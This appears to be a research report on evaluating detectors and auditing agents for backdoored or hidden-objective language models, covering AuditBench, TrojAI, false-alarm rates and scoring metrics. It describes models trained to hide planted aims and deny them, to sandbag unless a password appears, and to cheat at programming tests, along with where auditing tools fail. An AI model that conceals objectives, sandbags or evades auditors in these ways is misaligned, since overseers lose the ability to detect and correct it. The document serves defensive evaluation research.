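The team tested the models on prompts it had not used in training. Every model showed its behaviour more often than the untrained Llama did. KTO suppressed confessions better than imitation alone, and models trained on documents still confessed more readily than those trained on conversations.

An investigator agent then examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. Averaged over the tools, it identified the behaviour in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, which had learned from documents and been trained by imitation not to confess. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had been trained on conversations and then with KTO.

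The ranking of the tools also changed. The best tool overall was text completion with a helper, in which the agent's assistant model writes many plain-text openings and the suspect model continues them outside the usual chat format. White-box tools, which read or alter the suspect model's internal activity, did well only on the easiest group. The table compares agents using each type of tool with an agent that could only chat.

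| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Text completion with a helper | White-box tools, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | Succeeds in 86.6% of runs | 6.7 points better than chat |
| Documents | KTO | Succeeds in 82.6% of runs | 3.5 points worse than chat |
| Conversations | Imitation | Modest gain | About the same as chat |
| Conversations | KTO | At most 2.1 points better than chat | 3.8 points worse than chat |

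On the hardest group, nine of the twelve additional tools left the agent worse off than chat alone. (Even a tool that turns up real evidence may not help, if the agent fails to use it.)

Suppose a tester built a benchmark from only the easiest and hardest groups, with a share p of the models from the easiest. The average advantage of white-box tools over chat would be 6.7p − 3.8(1 − p) percentage points, which is zero when p is about 0.36. White-box tools would therefore appear better than chat if 40% of the models were easy, but worse if 30% were.

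Text completion probably worked partly because of the format of the training, since a model that learned its behaviour from documents is likely to reproduce something like them when it continues a plain text. Some tools may also have done best on the models trained by imitation for a simpler reason, which is that Sheshadri and colleagues refined their tools on 12 models, all from those two groups.

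AuditBench gives each of its four groups of models equal weight, including in the 58.0% overall success rate of its best tool. This is reasonable, but other weights are possible. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which kind of training best matches how hard future models will be to audit, and they recommend that tools be tested on models trained in many ways.

### Traces of how a model was made

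A detector can also succeed by recognising how model organisms were made. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed how easy this can be in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, using 33 organisms built on seven models. Some had learned false facts from invented documents, others gave dangerous advice or kept a word secret, and one had a preference for cats.

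They ran each organism and its original model on 10,000 passages of random web text, and looked at the first five tokens of each. At every one of those positions j they computed the average difference between the two models' activations in a middle layer:

δ_j = average over passages of (h_j after fine-tuning − h_j before fine-tuning)

The differences reflected the fine-tuning, even though the passages were unrelated to it. When Minder and colleagues translated the differences into words, those from a model trained on false facts about baking yielded "culinary". When they added a multiple of δ_j to this model's activations as it wrote and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it produced something like a cake recipe. An agent that saw these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the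 model, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting causes the trace. If every training example concerns cakes, the model can lower its error by favouring cakes whatever the prompt. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the trace, although in some cases the model then learned the intended behaviour less well. The researchers could not rule out other traces.

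This may help to explain why the AuditBench models trained on documents were easier to audit than those trained on conversations. All the documents concerned the planted behaviour, whereas the conversations were half ordinary chat. But the two groups of models also differ in other ways, including how readily they confess, so the explanation is only plausible.

A detector that reads such traces detects narrow fine-tuning. It could do equally well on a model openly trained to write about cakes, and it might find nothing in a model whose bad aim developed during long and varied training.

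Triggers can leave traces too. TrojAI used verbatim triggers, fixed wordings that the poisoned models completed unprompted. Microsoft's scanner relies on such leaks, and has much less evidence to use when the trigger is a topic or a manner of speaking. Of the 512 texts sampled from the Harry Potter model, only one related to its backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire". That question would not have triggered the backdoor because it was not obsessive.

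The detector tested on that model has the opposite weakness. It picks up prompts that are close in meaning to the trigger, so it can point an auditor towards Harry Potter but not towards an arbitrary string of characters, which no other prompt resembles in meaning. A benchmark would therefore favour Microsoft's approach if all its triggers were fixed strings, and this detector if they were all topics.

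TrojAI included both models trained from scratch and models fine-tuned from existing ones. The difference matters because detectors that subtract a reference model's weights have an advantage on fine-tuned models. A model trained from scratch has no earlier version to subtract. Results from one kind of model also don't reliably apply to another. Reese and colleagues report that techniques that worked on image recognition often failed on language, and that teams needed significant work to adapt them.

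### A sampling rule

Testers should get their models from several independent makers, none of whom has a detector in the test. Each maker should choose its own behaviours and write its own training data, because models from the same maker are likely to share traces that a detector can learn. Testers should also include any suitable released models as a separate family, even if there are only a few.

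The makers should also use several training methods. For hidden objectives, they should train on both conversations and documents, at least, and use more than one way of training the model not to confess. For backdoors, they should use both fixed strings and triggers that depend on meaning. They should mix unrelated material into the training data of most models, then check that the behaviour still works, since the mixing can weaken it. They should also include some models trained from scratch, though this will usually be too expensive for large models.

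Testers should not count near-copies as separate evidence. AV-Comparatives grouped variants of the same malware so that one prolific family would not dominate its test. Five backdoored Llama models from a 2024 competition differ essentially only in the string that triggers the backdoor. A detector that catches all five has solved one problem, so testers should count them as one test case.

Testers should report results separately for each family of models, meaning those that share a maker, a training method and a type of hidden behaviour. If they also publish an overall average, they should fix the weights before seeing any results, and report whether other reasonable weights would change the winner. Based on AuditBench's figures, a buyer worried about models trained on conversations and then with KTO should not pay much for any of the additional tools, however well the tools score overall.

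## Clean models and the cost of false alarms

Researchers often test a detector on many bad models and few clean ones. Microsoft's team tested its scanner on 13 clean models, Khilar's check for false alarms used six, and the agent in AuditBench never examines one. Clean models are less interesting to build, but without them testers can't distinguish a good detector from one that flags models too readily.

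### What one false alarm can cost

On 21 April 2010, the antivirus vendor McAfee released an update that caused its product to flag svchost.exe, a file Windows needs to run, as a virus. On computers with Windows XP Service Pack 3, the product removed the file, and the machines lost their network connections and kept restarting. A simple count of false alarms would have included this as one case, equal to a false alarm on a rarely used screensaver. McAfee withdrew the update within hours, so a laboratory that tested the product on another day would probably have missed the problem.

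AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test September 2015* (2015) grades each false alarm by how many people probably use the file, from level 1 for fewer than a hundred users to level 5 for hundreds of thousands or millions. A file with a valid digital signature moves up a level. The laboratory collects the clean files independently and leaves out files that come mainly from vendors. A vendor could otherwise submit files it knew its rivals flagged. Several alarms on the same software count as one.

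The grades do not affect the score. Products start to lose marks when they exceed ten false alarms, however obscure the files. AV-Comparatives argues that an alarm on an unimportant file probably comes from a general rule, and that the same rule could flag an important file next time. Its results support this, since 31 of the 35 false alarms from Avast's product came from one generic detection called "Evo-gen". The other products ranged from no false alarms (ESET, Microsoft and Panda) to 139 (Baidu).

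A false alarm about a language model can waste a lot of work, though it won't stop a computer from starting, as an antivirus false alarm can. In *LoRAScan*, Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that a user who gets an alarm about a whole adapter must either discard the adapter or find another way to make it safe.

The work a false alarm creates also depends on what the detector reports. A detector that reports only "backdoored" gives the auditor no hint about the trigger. Khilar's method returns a word such as "ledger", and the auditor can try phrases that contain it. If the backdoor is real, finding the trigger may take only minutes. If no phrase works, the auditor can't be sure whether the alarm was false or the rest of the trigger is still missing.

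### How often an alarm is right

Microsoft's scanner caught 36 of 41 backdoored models, or 88%. Suppose a detector catches the same share and also flags 1% of clean models. If a company scans 1,000 models and half have a backdoor, the detector flags about 440 backdoored models and 5 clean ones, so about 99% of its alarms are correct. If the company instead scans a repository of 100,000 models and only 100 have a backdoor, the detector flags 88 backdoored models and 999 clean ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct.

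In general, if b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are right = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

The table gives this share for a detection rate of 88%.

| Models with a backdoor | If 5% of clean models raise an alarm | If 1% do | If 0.1% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 66% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 47% | 90% |
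| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 8% | 47% |

Stefan Axelsson made this argument in 2000 about intrusion detection, which means searching computer activity for signs of a break-in. Break-ins account for a tiny part of that activity, and Axelsson concluded that such systems are limited more by their ability to avoid false alarms than by their ability to recognise attacks. The same holds in the repository, where catching every backdoored model would raise the share of alarms that are right from 8% to 9%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to 47%.

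Nobody knows the base rate for language models, and it surely differs between uses. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider their scanner well suited to public model repositories, where most uploads may be harmless. With the figures above, an alarm is more likely to be right than wrong only if more than about one model in 90 has a backdoor. A buyer with reason to distrust a supplier starts from a higher base rate, so the same alarm would be much more likely to be right.

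Testers should therefore publish the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, and perhaps a table like this one, so that buyers can apply their own guess about the base rate. The share of alarms that were right during the test is not useful to a buyer, because it depends on how many clean models the testers included.

### How much a small clean set can prove

Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on its 13 clean models, but a detector that flags 5% of clean models would have about an even chance of the same result.

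If the true false-alarm rate is f, the chance of no alarms on n clean models is (1 − f)ⁿ. By the usual convention, testers rule out any rate that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The highest rate they can't rule out, known as the 95% bound, is

f_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is 39% for six clean models and 21% for 13. For larger sets of n models, it is about 3/n. To get the bound down to 1%, a detector has to be tested on about 300 clean models without raising an alarm, or on about 470 if it raises one. A repository scanner might well need a bound of 0.1%, which requires about 3,000 clean models and no alarms.

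*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls Microsoft's scanner a significant defensive result and cites its zero false positives on 13 clean models. The detection result is impressive, but the clean set is too small to justify using the scanner on a whole repository. If the true false-alarm rate were 21% and one model in a thousand had a backdoor, fewer than one in 200 alarms would be correct. The true rate may well be far lower, but testing 13 models isn't enough to establish that.

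Human audits have the same problem. Treutlein and colleagues' auditor correctly cleared the two models, out of five, that had no sabotage training, but two correct verdicts are consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%.

A small clean set also makes it hard to rank detectors. Suppose one detector flags 1% of clean models and another flags 5%. In a test on six clean models, most likely neither would flag any. The two would then appear equally safe, and the one with the higher detection rate would rank higher.

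### When clean models differ from those used for calibration

The bounds assume that the clean models in the test resemble those on which people will use the detector. Khilar found that this assumption matters. To decide whether a model has a backdoor at all, the method compares the model's highest standardised score with a threshold, which is the highest score among some clean models that Khilar had kept aside.

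Setting a threshold this way requires many clean models. If the threshold is the highest score among m clean models, a new clean model of the same kind has a 1/(m + 1) chance of scoring higher and causing a false alarm. The study set its threshold for Qwen models from a single clean model, so the next one had about a one in two chance of exceeding it, although the study recorded no false alarms on Qwen.

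All the clean models in the earlier measurement shared one training recipe. Khilar then tried clean models with a different recipe. Two of the six clean models in this check were trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, the setting that controls how much each training step changes the weights. Both scored about 5% above the threshold, so the method flagged them.

Khilar corrected for this by rescaling each model's weight changes to the typical size for a clean fine-tune before computing the score. None of the six clean models then exceeded the threshold, and the method still flagged every backdoored model in that run. But the figures with and without the correction come from the same six models, so other clean models might give a different result. Other differences between recipes, such as the amount of data, could cause false alarms that this correction doesn't remove.

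Monitors, which judge prompts or answers instead of whole models, can have much larger clean sets because prompts are easy to collect. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) raises an alarm when a model produces more than ten tokens in a row with a probability above 0.99 each, since a triggered model often produces its planted answer with unusual confidence. Wang and colleagues tested it on equal numbers of prompts with and without a trigger. The average false-alarm rate ranged from 1.4% to 18.6%, depending on the model and the set of questions. Both extremes came from the same model, Qwen. They suspect that Qwen's original training data included questions like those in the worst set, which made its answers to them highly confident.

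On ordinary chat prompts, the false-alarm rate averaged between 3.8% and 6.0%, which would be a nuisance in any busy service. They nevertheless call the rate negligible in the vast majority of cases.

Obidov and colleagues also used a balanced test, with 12,475 triggered prompts and 12,475 clean ones. Their monitor looks for spikes of activity inside an adapter. It rejected 98.5% of the triggered prompts and 3.4% of the clean ones, so about 97% of its alarms were right. If one prompt in a thousand carried a trigger, about 3% of its alarms would be right. A balanced set is a sensible way to measure detection and false alarm rates, as long as nobody assumes that real use has the same mix of prompts.

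The threshold missed its planned false-alarm rate in this case too. Obidov and colleagues set it using 40 clean prompts from a general collection of instructions, at a level that should flag about 0.1% of clean prompts if the scores are normally distributed. The rate in the test was more than 30 times higher. The scores may not be normally distributed, or the clean prompts in the test may have differed from the 40 used to set the threshold.

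They also reran ConfGuard with its original settings but on other models and tasks. In the worst case, it rejected 82% of the clean prompts and none of the triggered ones. A competitor's rerun deserves some suspicion, but Wang and colleagues' own figures for Qwen already differed more than tenfold between question sets. ConfGuard's false-alarm rate therefore means little unless we know which clean prompts were used to measure it.

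### AuditBench has no clean models

All 56 models in AuditBench have a planted behaviour, and the investigator agent is told in its instructions that "there IS a specific quirk" in the model. Only one of its ten guesses per run has to be right, and there is no penalty for wrong guesses.

Sheshadri and colleagues used the unmodified Llama model as a baseline to confirm that training had strengthened the planted behaviours and to look for side effects. They did not have the agent audit that model. Their success rates therefore measure how well an agent identifies a behaviour that it knows is there, and provide no false-alarm rate.

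The rule on guesses makes this worse. AuditBench has 14 behaviours, each in the same number of models. An agent that knew the list could submit the same ten behaviours every time, without looking at the model, and succeed in 10 out of 14 cases (71%), whereas the best real tool reached 58.0%. Nobody suggests that the agents did this, but a test with clean models and a penalty for wrong guesses would expose the strategy.

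There is also some evidence that the agent would raise false alarms on clean models. One of its tools, honesty steering, adds a vector to the model's activations that is intended to make its answers more truthful. Steered models often claimed to have misaligned aims they did not have, and the agent pursued these false leads. Its success rate with this tool was 22.3%, compared with 35.5% for chat alone. A clean model might produce similar false confessions, and the agent would have no hidden behaviour to find instead.

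Training can also introduce oddities unrelated to any hidden objective. In the first version of AuditBench, about 11% of the training pairs for KTO, the harsher of the two methods for suppressing confessions, contained a user's message where the model's answer should have been. Some of the resulting models finished their answer and then wrote the user's reply. An automated check found this in 20.3% of the transcripts it sampled, and nearly all the affected transcripts came from KTO models. The team corrected the data and retrained those models. Otherwise, a detector could have flagged half the benchmark because of this bug, and without clean models nobody could have seen the mistake in its score.

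Even an unmodified model has quirks. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the ones Llama already had, so an agent may report a real problem that nobody planted. The benchmark counts such a report as a wrong guess.

AuditBench is still useful for comparing tools when an auditor already has good reason to believe that a model hides something. To test whether the tools can detect if a model has a hidden objective, testers would have to train clean counterparts the same way, but without the planted behaviour. They would also have to stop telling the agent that there is something to find, and accept "nothing found" as an answer.

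### A rule for clean models

Testers should include several kinds of clean model, because each can expose a different mistake.

| Kind of clean model | Example | Mistake it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tunes from many recipes | Chat, coding and translation models with different learning rates and amounts of data | The detector reacts to unfamiliar training |
| Counterparts of the bad models | A model with the same training as a model organism, minus the hidden behaviour | The detector reacts to the way testers make model organisms |
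| Decoys with harmless conditional behaviour | A model that fills in a template after a documented command | The detector reacts to anything that resembles a trigger |
| Models with odd but innocent habits | A model that sometimes writes the user's next message | The detector reacts to anything strange |

Decoys need care because they come close to the definition of a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues define a sleeper agent as a model that behaves differently when its input contains a trigger. They add that the triggered behaviour is typically malicious, but their formula doesn't require it. By the formula alone, a company's language model that returns a blank invoice whenever a message starts with "/invoice" would count. If the model's documentation describes the command, the behaviour isn't hidden, and testers should label the model clean. They should count an alarm with no explanation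 on such a model as false. If the detector correctly describes the harmless command, they should record that separately, since the owner could quickly dismiss the alarm.

In Khilar's experiments, the models with the trigger "Quartz ledger:" also learned decoy prefixes such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", after which they answered correctly. These decoys prevent a method from succeeding merely by detecting that some prefix is special. An attacker had left the early layers untrained in some models with the trigger "Pelican dossier:", and for some of these the method returned a wrong word from a decoy, such as "folder". But all these decoys were inside backdoored models, so they tested only whether the method named the right phrase. Testers also need models that contain decoys and no backdoor.

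Testers should not use failed model organisms as clean models. Khilar describes a Qwen model that lost its backdoor when its early layers were trained further on clean data. The detection method still ranked part of the old trigger first. An alarm on such a model is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong, so the model belongs among the undecided ones, along with those in which ordinary training has left an exploitable weakness.

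Testers can get many ordinary fine-tunes from public repositories, preferably ones with published training data, because nobody can vouch that the others are clean. They should not accept clean models from detector developers. They could also follow AV-Comparatives in reporting how widely people use each wrongly flagged model, without letting this change the score.

The number of recipes matters as well as the number of models. If a detector tends to flag either all the models from a recipe or none of them, ten models from that recipe provide little more evidence than one. Suppose a detector raises no alarms on 300 clean models, ten from each of 30 recipes. Its testers can claim an upper bound of about 1% on the false-alarm rate for new models made with those recipes. For models made with other recipes, the sample is effectively only 30, so the bound is closer to 10%.

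## What the detector may see, how it is set up and how much it may compute

A product's detection rate also depends on the conditions under which it runs. In March 2026, AV-Comparatives tested 20 consumer antivirus products on the same 10,000 malicious files. Its *Malware Protection Test* (2026) gives three rates for each product: the share of files it detected when scanning offline, the share it detected when scanning with an internet connection, and the share it had stopped after the testers also ran the files that the scans missed.

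| Product | Offline scan | Online scan | Stopped in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| K7 | 95.1% | 95.1% | 99.59% |
| McAfee | 86.1% | 99.2% | 99.97% |
| Trend Micro | 85.6% | 93.4% | 99.09% |
| Panda | 56.1% | 88.2% | 99.17% |

K7 beat McAfee by nine points offline, but in the full test it missed 41 files and McAfee missed three. Panda detected little more than half the files offline but tied with Trend Micro in the full test. A comparison of model detectors can mislead in the same way if one detector had access to the model's weights and another could only chat with the model.

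### From scanning a folder to testing the whole product

Early antivirus tests mostly scanned folders of files, which is easy to repeat but leaves out any protection that works only when malware runs. AMTSO's *Best Practices for Dynamic Testing* (2016), first adopted in October 2008, states that exposing a computer to a live threat is more realistic and is the only way to test some technologies. Live tests are hard to reproduce because products update themselves and some malware stops working when a server it relies on disappears.

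Many testers kept measuring single features. In June 2010, *AV Testing Body Approves New Guidelines for Anti-Malware Products* (Prince, 2010) reported AMTSO's complaint that some tests even disabled parts of a product to isolate one layer of protection. AMTSO's *Whole-Product Testing Guidelines* (2016), first adopted in May 2010, recommend judging a product by whether the user ends up protected. Features often work together to stop an attack, which testers can't see by testing each feature separately and combining the results. One feature may also block part of an attack while the rest gets through.

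To test the whole product, testers had to decide how to set it up. AMTSO accepts default settings, settings chosen by the tester and settings agreed with the vendor, as long as the tester publishes them. AV-TEST's *Test modules under Windows protection* describes a common compromise, in which home products run with default settings and the makers of corporate products may specify theirs. A vendor who can choose the settings could pick ones that suit the test better than they suit customers. AMTSO therefore wants testers to measure detection, false alarms and speed with the same settings. Otherwise a vendor could score well on detection with a strict setting and on false alarms with a lenient one.

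Some products ask the user what to do, so testers also need a rule for how to answer. According to AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test Methodology*, its testers always click "Allow". If the malware then infects the machine, they record the case as "user-dependent", which earns the product half a point in the laboratory's March 2026 test.

Products that query the vendor's servers are harder to compare, since the tester can't freeze those servers. AMTSO's *Best Practices for Testing in-the-Cloud Security Products* (2016) notes that a product tested later has an advantage, because its vendor has had more time to discover the threat. Even a slow scanner gains a little time this way. To deal with this, AV-Comparatives updates every product before each case and sends the same malicious address to all the machines at once.

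### What each family of detector needs

Testers of model detectors have to make similar choices, and the families differ much more in what they need than antivirus products do.

| Family | Cannot work without | Other conditions that change its results |
|---|---|---|
| Weight analysis | The weights | A reference model, clean fine-tunes for calibration, labelled examples of bad models |
| Probes | The model's internal activity | Example prompts from which to build the probe |
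| Trigger reconstruction | The weights, for scanners like Microsoft's | Computing time, a hint about the likely misbehaviour |
| Investigator agents | A way to chat with the model | Extra tools, the number of queries, the language model that runs the agent |
| Human auditors | Conversations with the model, or transcripts of them | Working hours, skill, help from an agent |

Weight analysis works best on fine-tuned models when there is a reference model to subtract, but Reese and colleagues report that trigger reconstruction did better on models trained from scratch. A tester who supplies only fine-tuned models and their originals therefore favors weight analysis.

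The number of labelled examples also matters, because some detectors use them to learn how bad models differ from clean ones. TrojAI released 1,000 example models for its first image round in June 2020, but only 11 for a round on large language models in October 2024. In some later rounds, detector developers got one clean model and one poisoned one. According to Reese and colleagues, the programme cut the numbers to encourage detectors that need little calibration. A detector that learns from hundreds of examples might have won the early rounds but not worked in the later ones.

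TrojAI also fixed the hardware. Each detector originally ran on a virtual machine with ten processor cores, 128 gigabytes of memory and one graphics processor, and had no internet access. The fixed hardware kept computing power equal, and the internet ban kept the test models secret. But the ban would also exclude any investigator agent that runs on a commercial language model over the internet. Such an agent resembles a cloud antivirus product. Its provider can change the underlying model at any time, and everything the suspect model writes is sent outside the laboratory. Testers who want to include these agents need an agreement with the provider or a copy of the model on their own machines.

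Extra computing can make up for a weak detector. Anthropic's investigator agent, for instance, went from 13% success to 42% when the company pooled many runs. If one run succeeds with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 13%, four runs give a 43% chance of at least one right answer. Somebody still has to recognise that answer among the four, so Anthropic's pooling may still have added something. But comparing one run of one agent with four runs of another mostly compares their compute budgets. False alarms also accumulate with repetition. If a model fails whenever any of four runs raises an alarm, a detector that flags 1% of clean models per run will flag about 4%.

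Human help is the hardest condition to standardise. TrojAI ran every detector unattended, partly because researchers who had their own copies of the test models might have solved the problem themselves. The person who caught the saboteurs for Treutlein and colleagues normally does this job in Anthropic's audits of new models, so another auditor might have done worse. Even an automatic detector can require human work afterwards. Khilar's method, for example, returns a single word, and someone has to find the full trigger from it. Testers should do this follow-up either for every detector, counting the hours, or for none.

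### Two auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to hide something and other people try to find out what it is. Marks and colleagues ran the best-known one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The Llama model that adds needless decimal places and hides its aim of pleasing reward models is a replication of the model they trained. Four teams of researchers investigated the original model without knowing its objective, and three found it.

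Three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between 19% and 99%, and the teams could not play again once they knew the answer. Anthropic therefore had its agents replay the game many times. Interpretability tools, which read the model's internal activity, were key to winning, as was a search tool that finds training documents by their meaning. A buyer who has only downloaded the model can't search its training data, so the agents' success rate is weak evidence of what that buyer could achieve. Anthropic also developed the agents on this same game, which may have inflated their score. It warns that they sometimes struggle where a person wouldn't, for example in keeping track of a long investigation, so different tools might be most useful to human teams.

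In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute varied access within a single game. A blue team had to identify which of five models were sandbagging, or concealing what they could do. A red team had trained two of the models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and had trained the other three, which were benign, to have distracting habits such as using double negatives. The blue team could compare all five with a weaker model that it knew to be benign.

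In the first phase, the blue team could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, but could not train the models. It spent up to 160 person-hours and classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and flagging all three benign models. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models on up to 16 correct answers. It caught the sandbagger it had missed, but still misclassified three of the five models.

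Permission to train clearly gave the team a better tool. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, although it also improved some benign models, which made it prone to false alarms. The change in the score is weaker evidence, because there were only five models and the team had already spent weeks of staff time on them by the second phase. To measure the value of the extra access, testers would need separate teams with equal hours, some with permission to train and some without.

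Treutlein and colleagues' auditor got all five models right in two hours, but this doesn't show that it is better than the institute's team, because that team faced a red team that was trying to beat it.

### Why good tools can fail in an agent's hands

AuditBench raises much the same issue as the old antivirus dispute over whether to scan files or test whole products. Sheshadri and colleagues first tested each tool alone by applying it to a model and asking another language model whether the output contained enough information to identify the hidden behaviour. Then they gave the tool to an investigator agent and counted how often the agent found the behaviour. Tools that did well alone often failed to help the agent.

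The agent's success rate was 35.5% with chat alone, 58.0% with text completion and a helper model, and 22.3% with honesty steering. Sheshadri and colleagues offer three explanations for the gap.

The agent often does not use a good tool. When it had plain text completion without the helper, in two-thirds of runs it did not call the tool at all, and its overall success rate was about the same as with chat alone. The helper version gives no deeper access to the suspect model, but the agent no longer has to think of openings itself.

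Noisy tools can also mislead the agent. Honesty steering produces false confessions. Petri, an auditing program that holds many test conversations with a model, had a similar effect. Agents that read its summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of the agents with summaries spent their questions on ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Agents with the summaries succeeded in 30.9% of runs on average, but Petri did help with some behaviors. With it, the agent found a model's habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found a concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60.

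Finally, the agent may see the evidence and still not work out what it means. On the model that cheats at impossible programming problems, a sparse autoencoder (a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into describable features) pointed to the format of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. The agent can sometimes use the tool, since it raised success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16 on a model biased against AI regulation.

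These explanations concern one agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve. A ranking of tools therefore applies to a particular agent. A buyer needs results for the tool and agent together, but testing tools alone still helps explain why a product fails, much as AMTSO finds it instructive to record which feature stopped an attack.

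The comparison also leaves out some of the compute used. Each agent could write 25,000 tokens before it had to give its guesses, but this limit did not include the output of its tools. Text completion with a helper uses a second language model and many extra samples from the suspect, and Petri ran 106 test scenarios on each model. The 58.0% is a fair measure of what the tool can add, but an agent with only chat might have done better than 35.5% with the same total compute.

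### Separate classes by access, and results against cost

Any test conditions will favour some family of detectors. A chat-only test excludes weight analysis, and a limit of a few minutes per model may exclude trigger reconstruction. Dropping all limits would favour teams with the most computing power. Testers can largely avoid this bias by running separate test classes, each based on the access that some real user has.

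| Class | What the detector gets | Who has this access |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Messages and system prompts | A customer of an online service |
| Free text | Also raw text completion, and control over how an answer begins | A customer whose provider permits it |
| Weights | Also the model's files, so that it can read internal activity and fine-tune | A buyer who downloads the model |
| Reference | Also the trusted model from which the suspect was fine-tuned | A buyer who knows and trusts the original |
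| Developer | Also the training data | The company that trained the model |

AuditBench calls text completion a black-box tool because it doesn't read the model's internal activity. But someone using an ordinary chat window can't do text completion, so chat and text completion need separate classes.

Each class allows all the access of the class above it, so a detector that needs little access can enter the later classes too. This helps prevent every product from winning a small category of its own. Buyers should know if a detector that only chats with the model beats all the others in the weights class. On AuditBench, tools that only sampled text beat those that read internal activity.

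Within a class, all detectors should get the same labelled examples and the same information about what to look for. Each developer should choose one configuration before seeing the test models, and the testers should use it on both bad and clean models. For detectors that rely on outside services, the testers should record the versions and dates, and run competing detectors over the same period.

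Speed needs its own measurement. AMTSO recognised this in 2010, when it adopted its *Performance Testing Guidelines* (2016), on speed and resource use, alongside its whole-product guidelines. Testers of model detectors should record computing time, queries to the suspect model, tokens written by any helper model and hours of human work. They can convert these into money at published prices, then plot each detector's detection rate against its cost per model, with all detectors set to the same false-alarm rate. Developers should be able to enter their detectors at several budgets, and the cost should include every repeated run.

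Often, no single detector would be best across the whole plot. Treutlein and colleagues' auditor needed about 24 minutes per model, which is little time for a company about to release one. At that pace, a repository of 100,000 models would take 40,000 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work. The repository needs a much faster detector, even if it misses more. It can then run slower detectors only on the models that the fast one flags.

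## Turning verdicts into scores and rankings

Developers work towards whatever score the testers publish, so the choice of score affects how they build their detectors as well as who wins. TrojAI changed its main score partway through the programme after seeing how developers responded to the original one.

### From cross-entropy to ROC-AUC

In TrojAI, a detector gave each model a number p between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the model had a backdoor. At first, the testers judged detectors mainly by cross-entropy. With y = 1 for a backdoored model and y = 0 for a clean one, the cross-entropy over N models is

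cross-entropy = −(1/N) Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Lower log loss is better. A detector that always answers 0.5 has an average loss of about 0.69. On a clean model, an answer of 0.9 adds 2.3 to the sum being averaged, 0.99 adds 4.6, and exactly 1 makes the sum infinite.

Reese and colleagues report that the early detectors were often right if any probability of 0.5 or more counted as an alarm, but that their probabilities were poorly calibrated. When a well-calibrated detector gives models a probability of 0.9, about nine in ten of them have a backdoor. The teams spent a lot of time adjusting the probabilities, and they also learned to clip them, which means replacing extreme values with more moderate ones. Suppose a detector gives only 0.01 or 0.99 and is wrong about one model in ten. Its cross-entropy is 0.47. Changing the two values to 0.1 and 0.9 lowers the cross-entropy to 0.33,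 although the detector still catches the same models.

Calibration can help a buyer judge how far to trust an alarm. But about half of TrojAI's models had backdoors, so probabilities calibrated on them would be much too high in a repository where backdoors are rare.

The programme eventually switched to ROC-AUC, the measure that other researchers call AUROC. It depends only on the order in which a detector ranks the models:

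ROC-AUC = (pairs in the right order + ½ · ties) / (all pairs)

Each pair has one backdoored and one clean model, and is in the right order if the backdoored model gets the higher number. The two scores can disagree even on four models.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model 1 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Backdoored model 2 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Clean model 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Clean model 2 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
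| Cross-entropy (lower is better) | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| ROC-AUC (higher is better) | 1.00 | 0.75 |

With a threshold of 0.5, detector A classifies all four models correctly and detector B gets two wrong. B still has the better cross-entropy, because its scores for the two models it gets right are close to 0 or 1, while all of A's scores are close to 0.5.

Similarly, one team's weight analysis in TrojAI had a ROC-AUC of 0.95 in both a language round and a reinforcement learning round, but its cross-entropy was 0.09 in the first and 0.23 in the second. In a later round on malware classifiers, its cross-entropy was 0.97, which is worse than assigning every model a probability of 0.5, although its ranking was clearly better than chance, with a ROC-AUC of 0.72. Reese and colleagues attributed the high cross-entropy values to occasional mistakes made with high confidence.

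### What ROC-AUC hides

The ROC curve plots a detector's detection rate against its false-alarm rate at every threshold, and ROC-AUC is the area under that curve. Only false-alarm rates below 1% matter to a repository, but they contribute at most 0.01 to the area. Most of the area comes from false-alarm rates that no user would accept.

Suppose a detector ranks 80% of the backdoored models above every clean model and the other 20% below every clean model. Its ROC-AUC is 0.80. A second detector ranks all the backdoored models above 90% of the clean ones but below the remaining 10%. Its ROC-AUC is 0.90, but it can't catch any backdoored model without also flagging at least 10% of the clean ones.

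Testers can avoid this by reporting the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. They choose a false-alarm rate that users could tolerate, such as 1%, and set each detector's threshold so that it flags no more than that share of clean models. Then they measure the share of backdoored models it flags. In the example, the detector with the lower ROC-AUC catches 80% of backdoored models and the other catches none.

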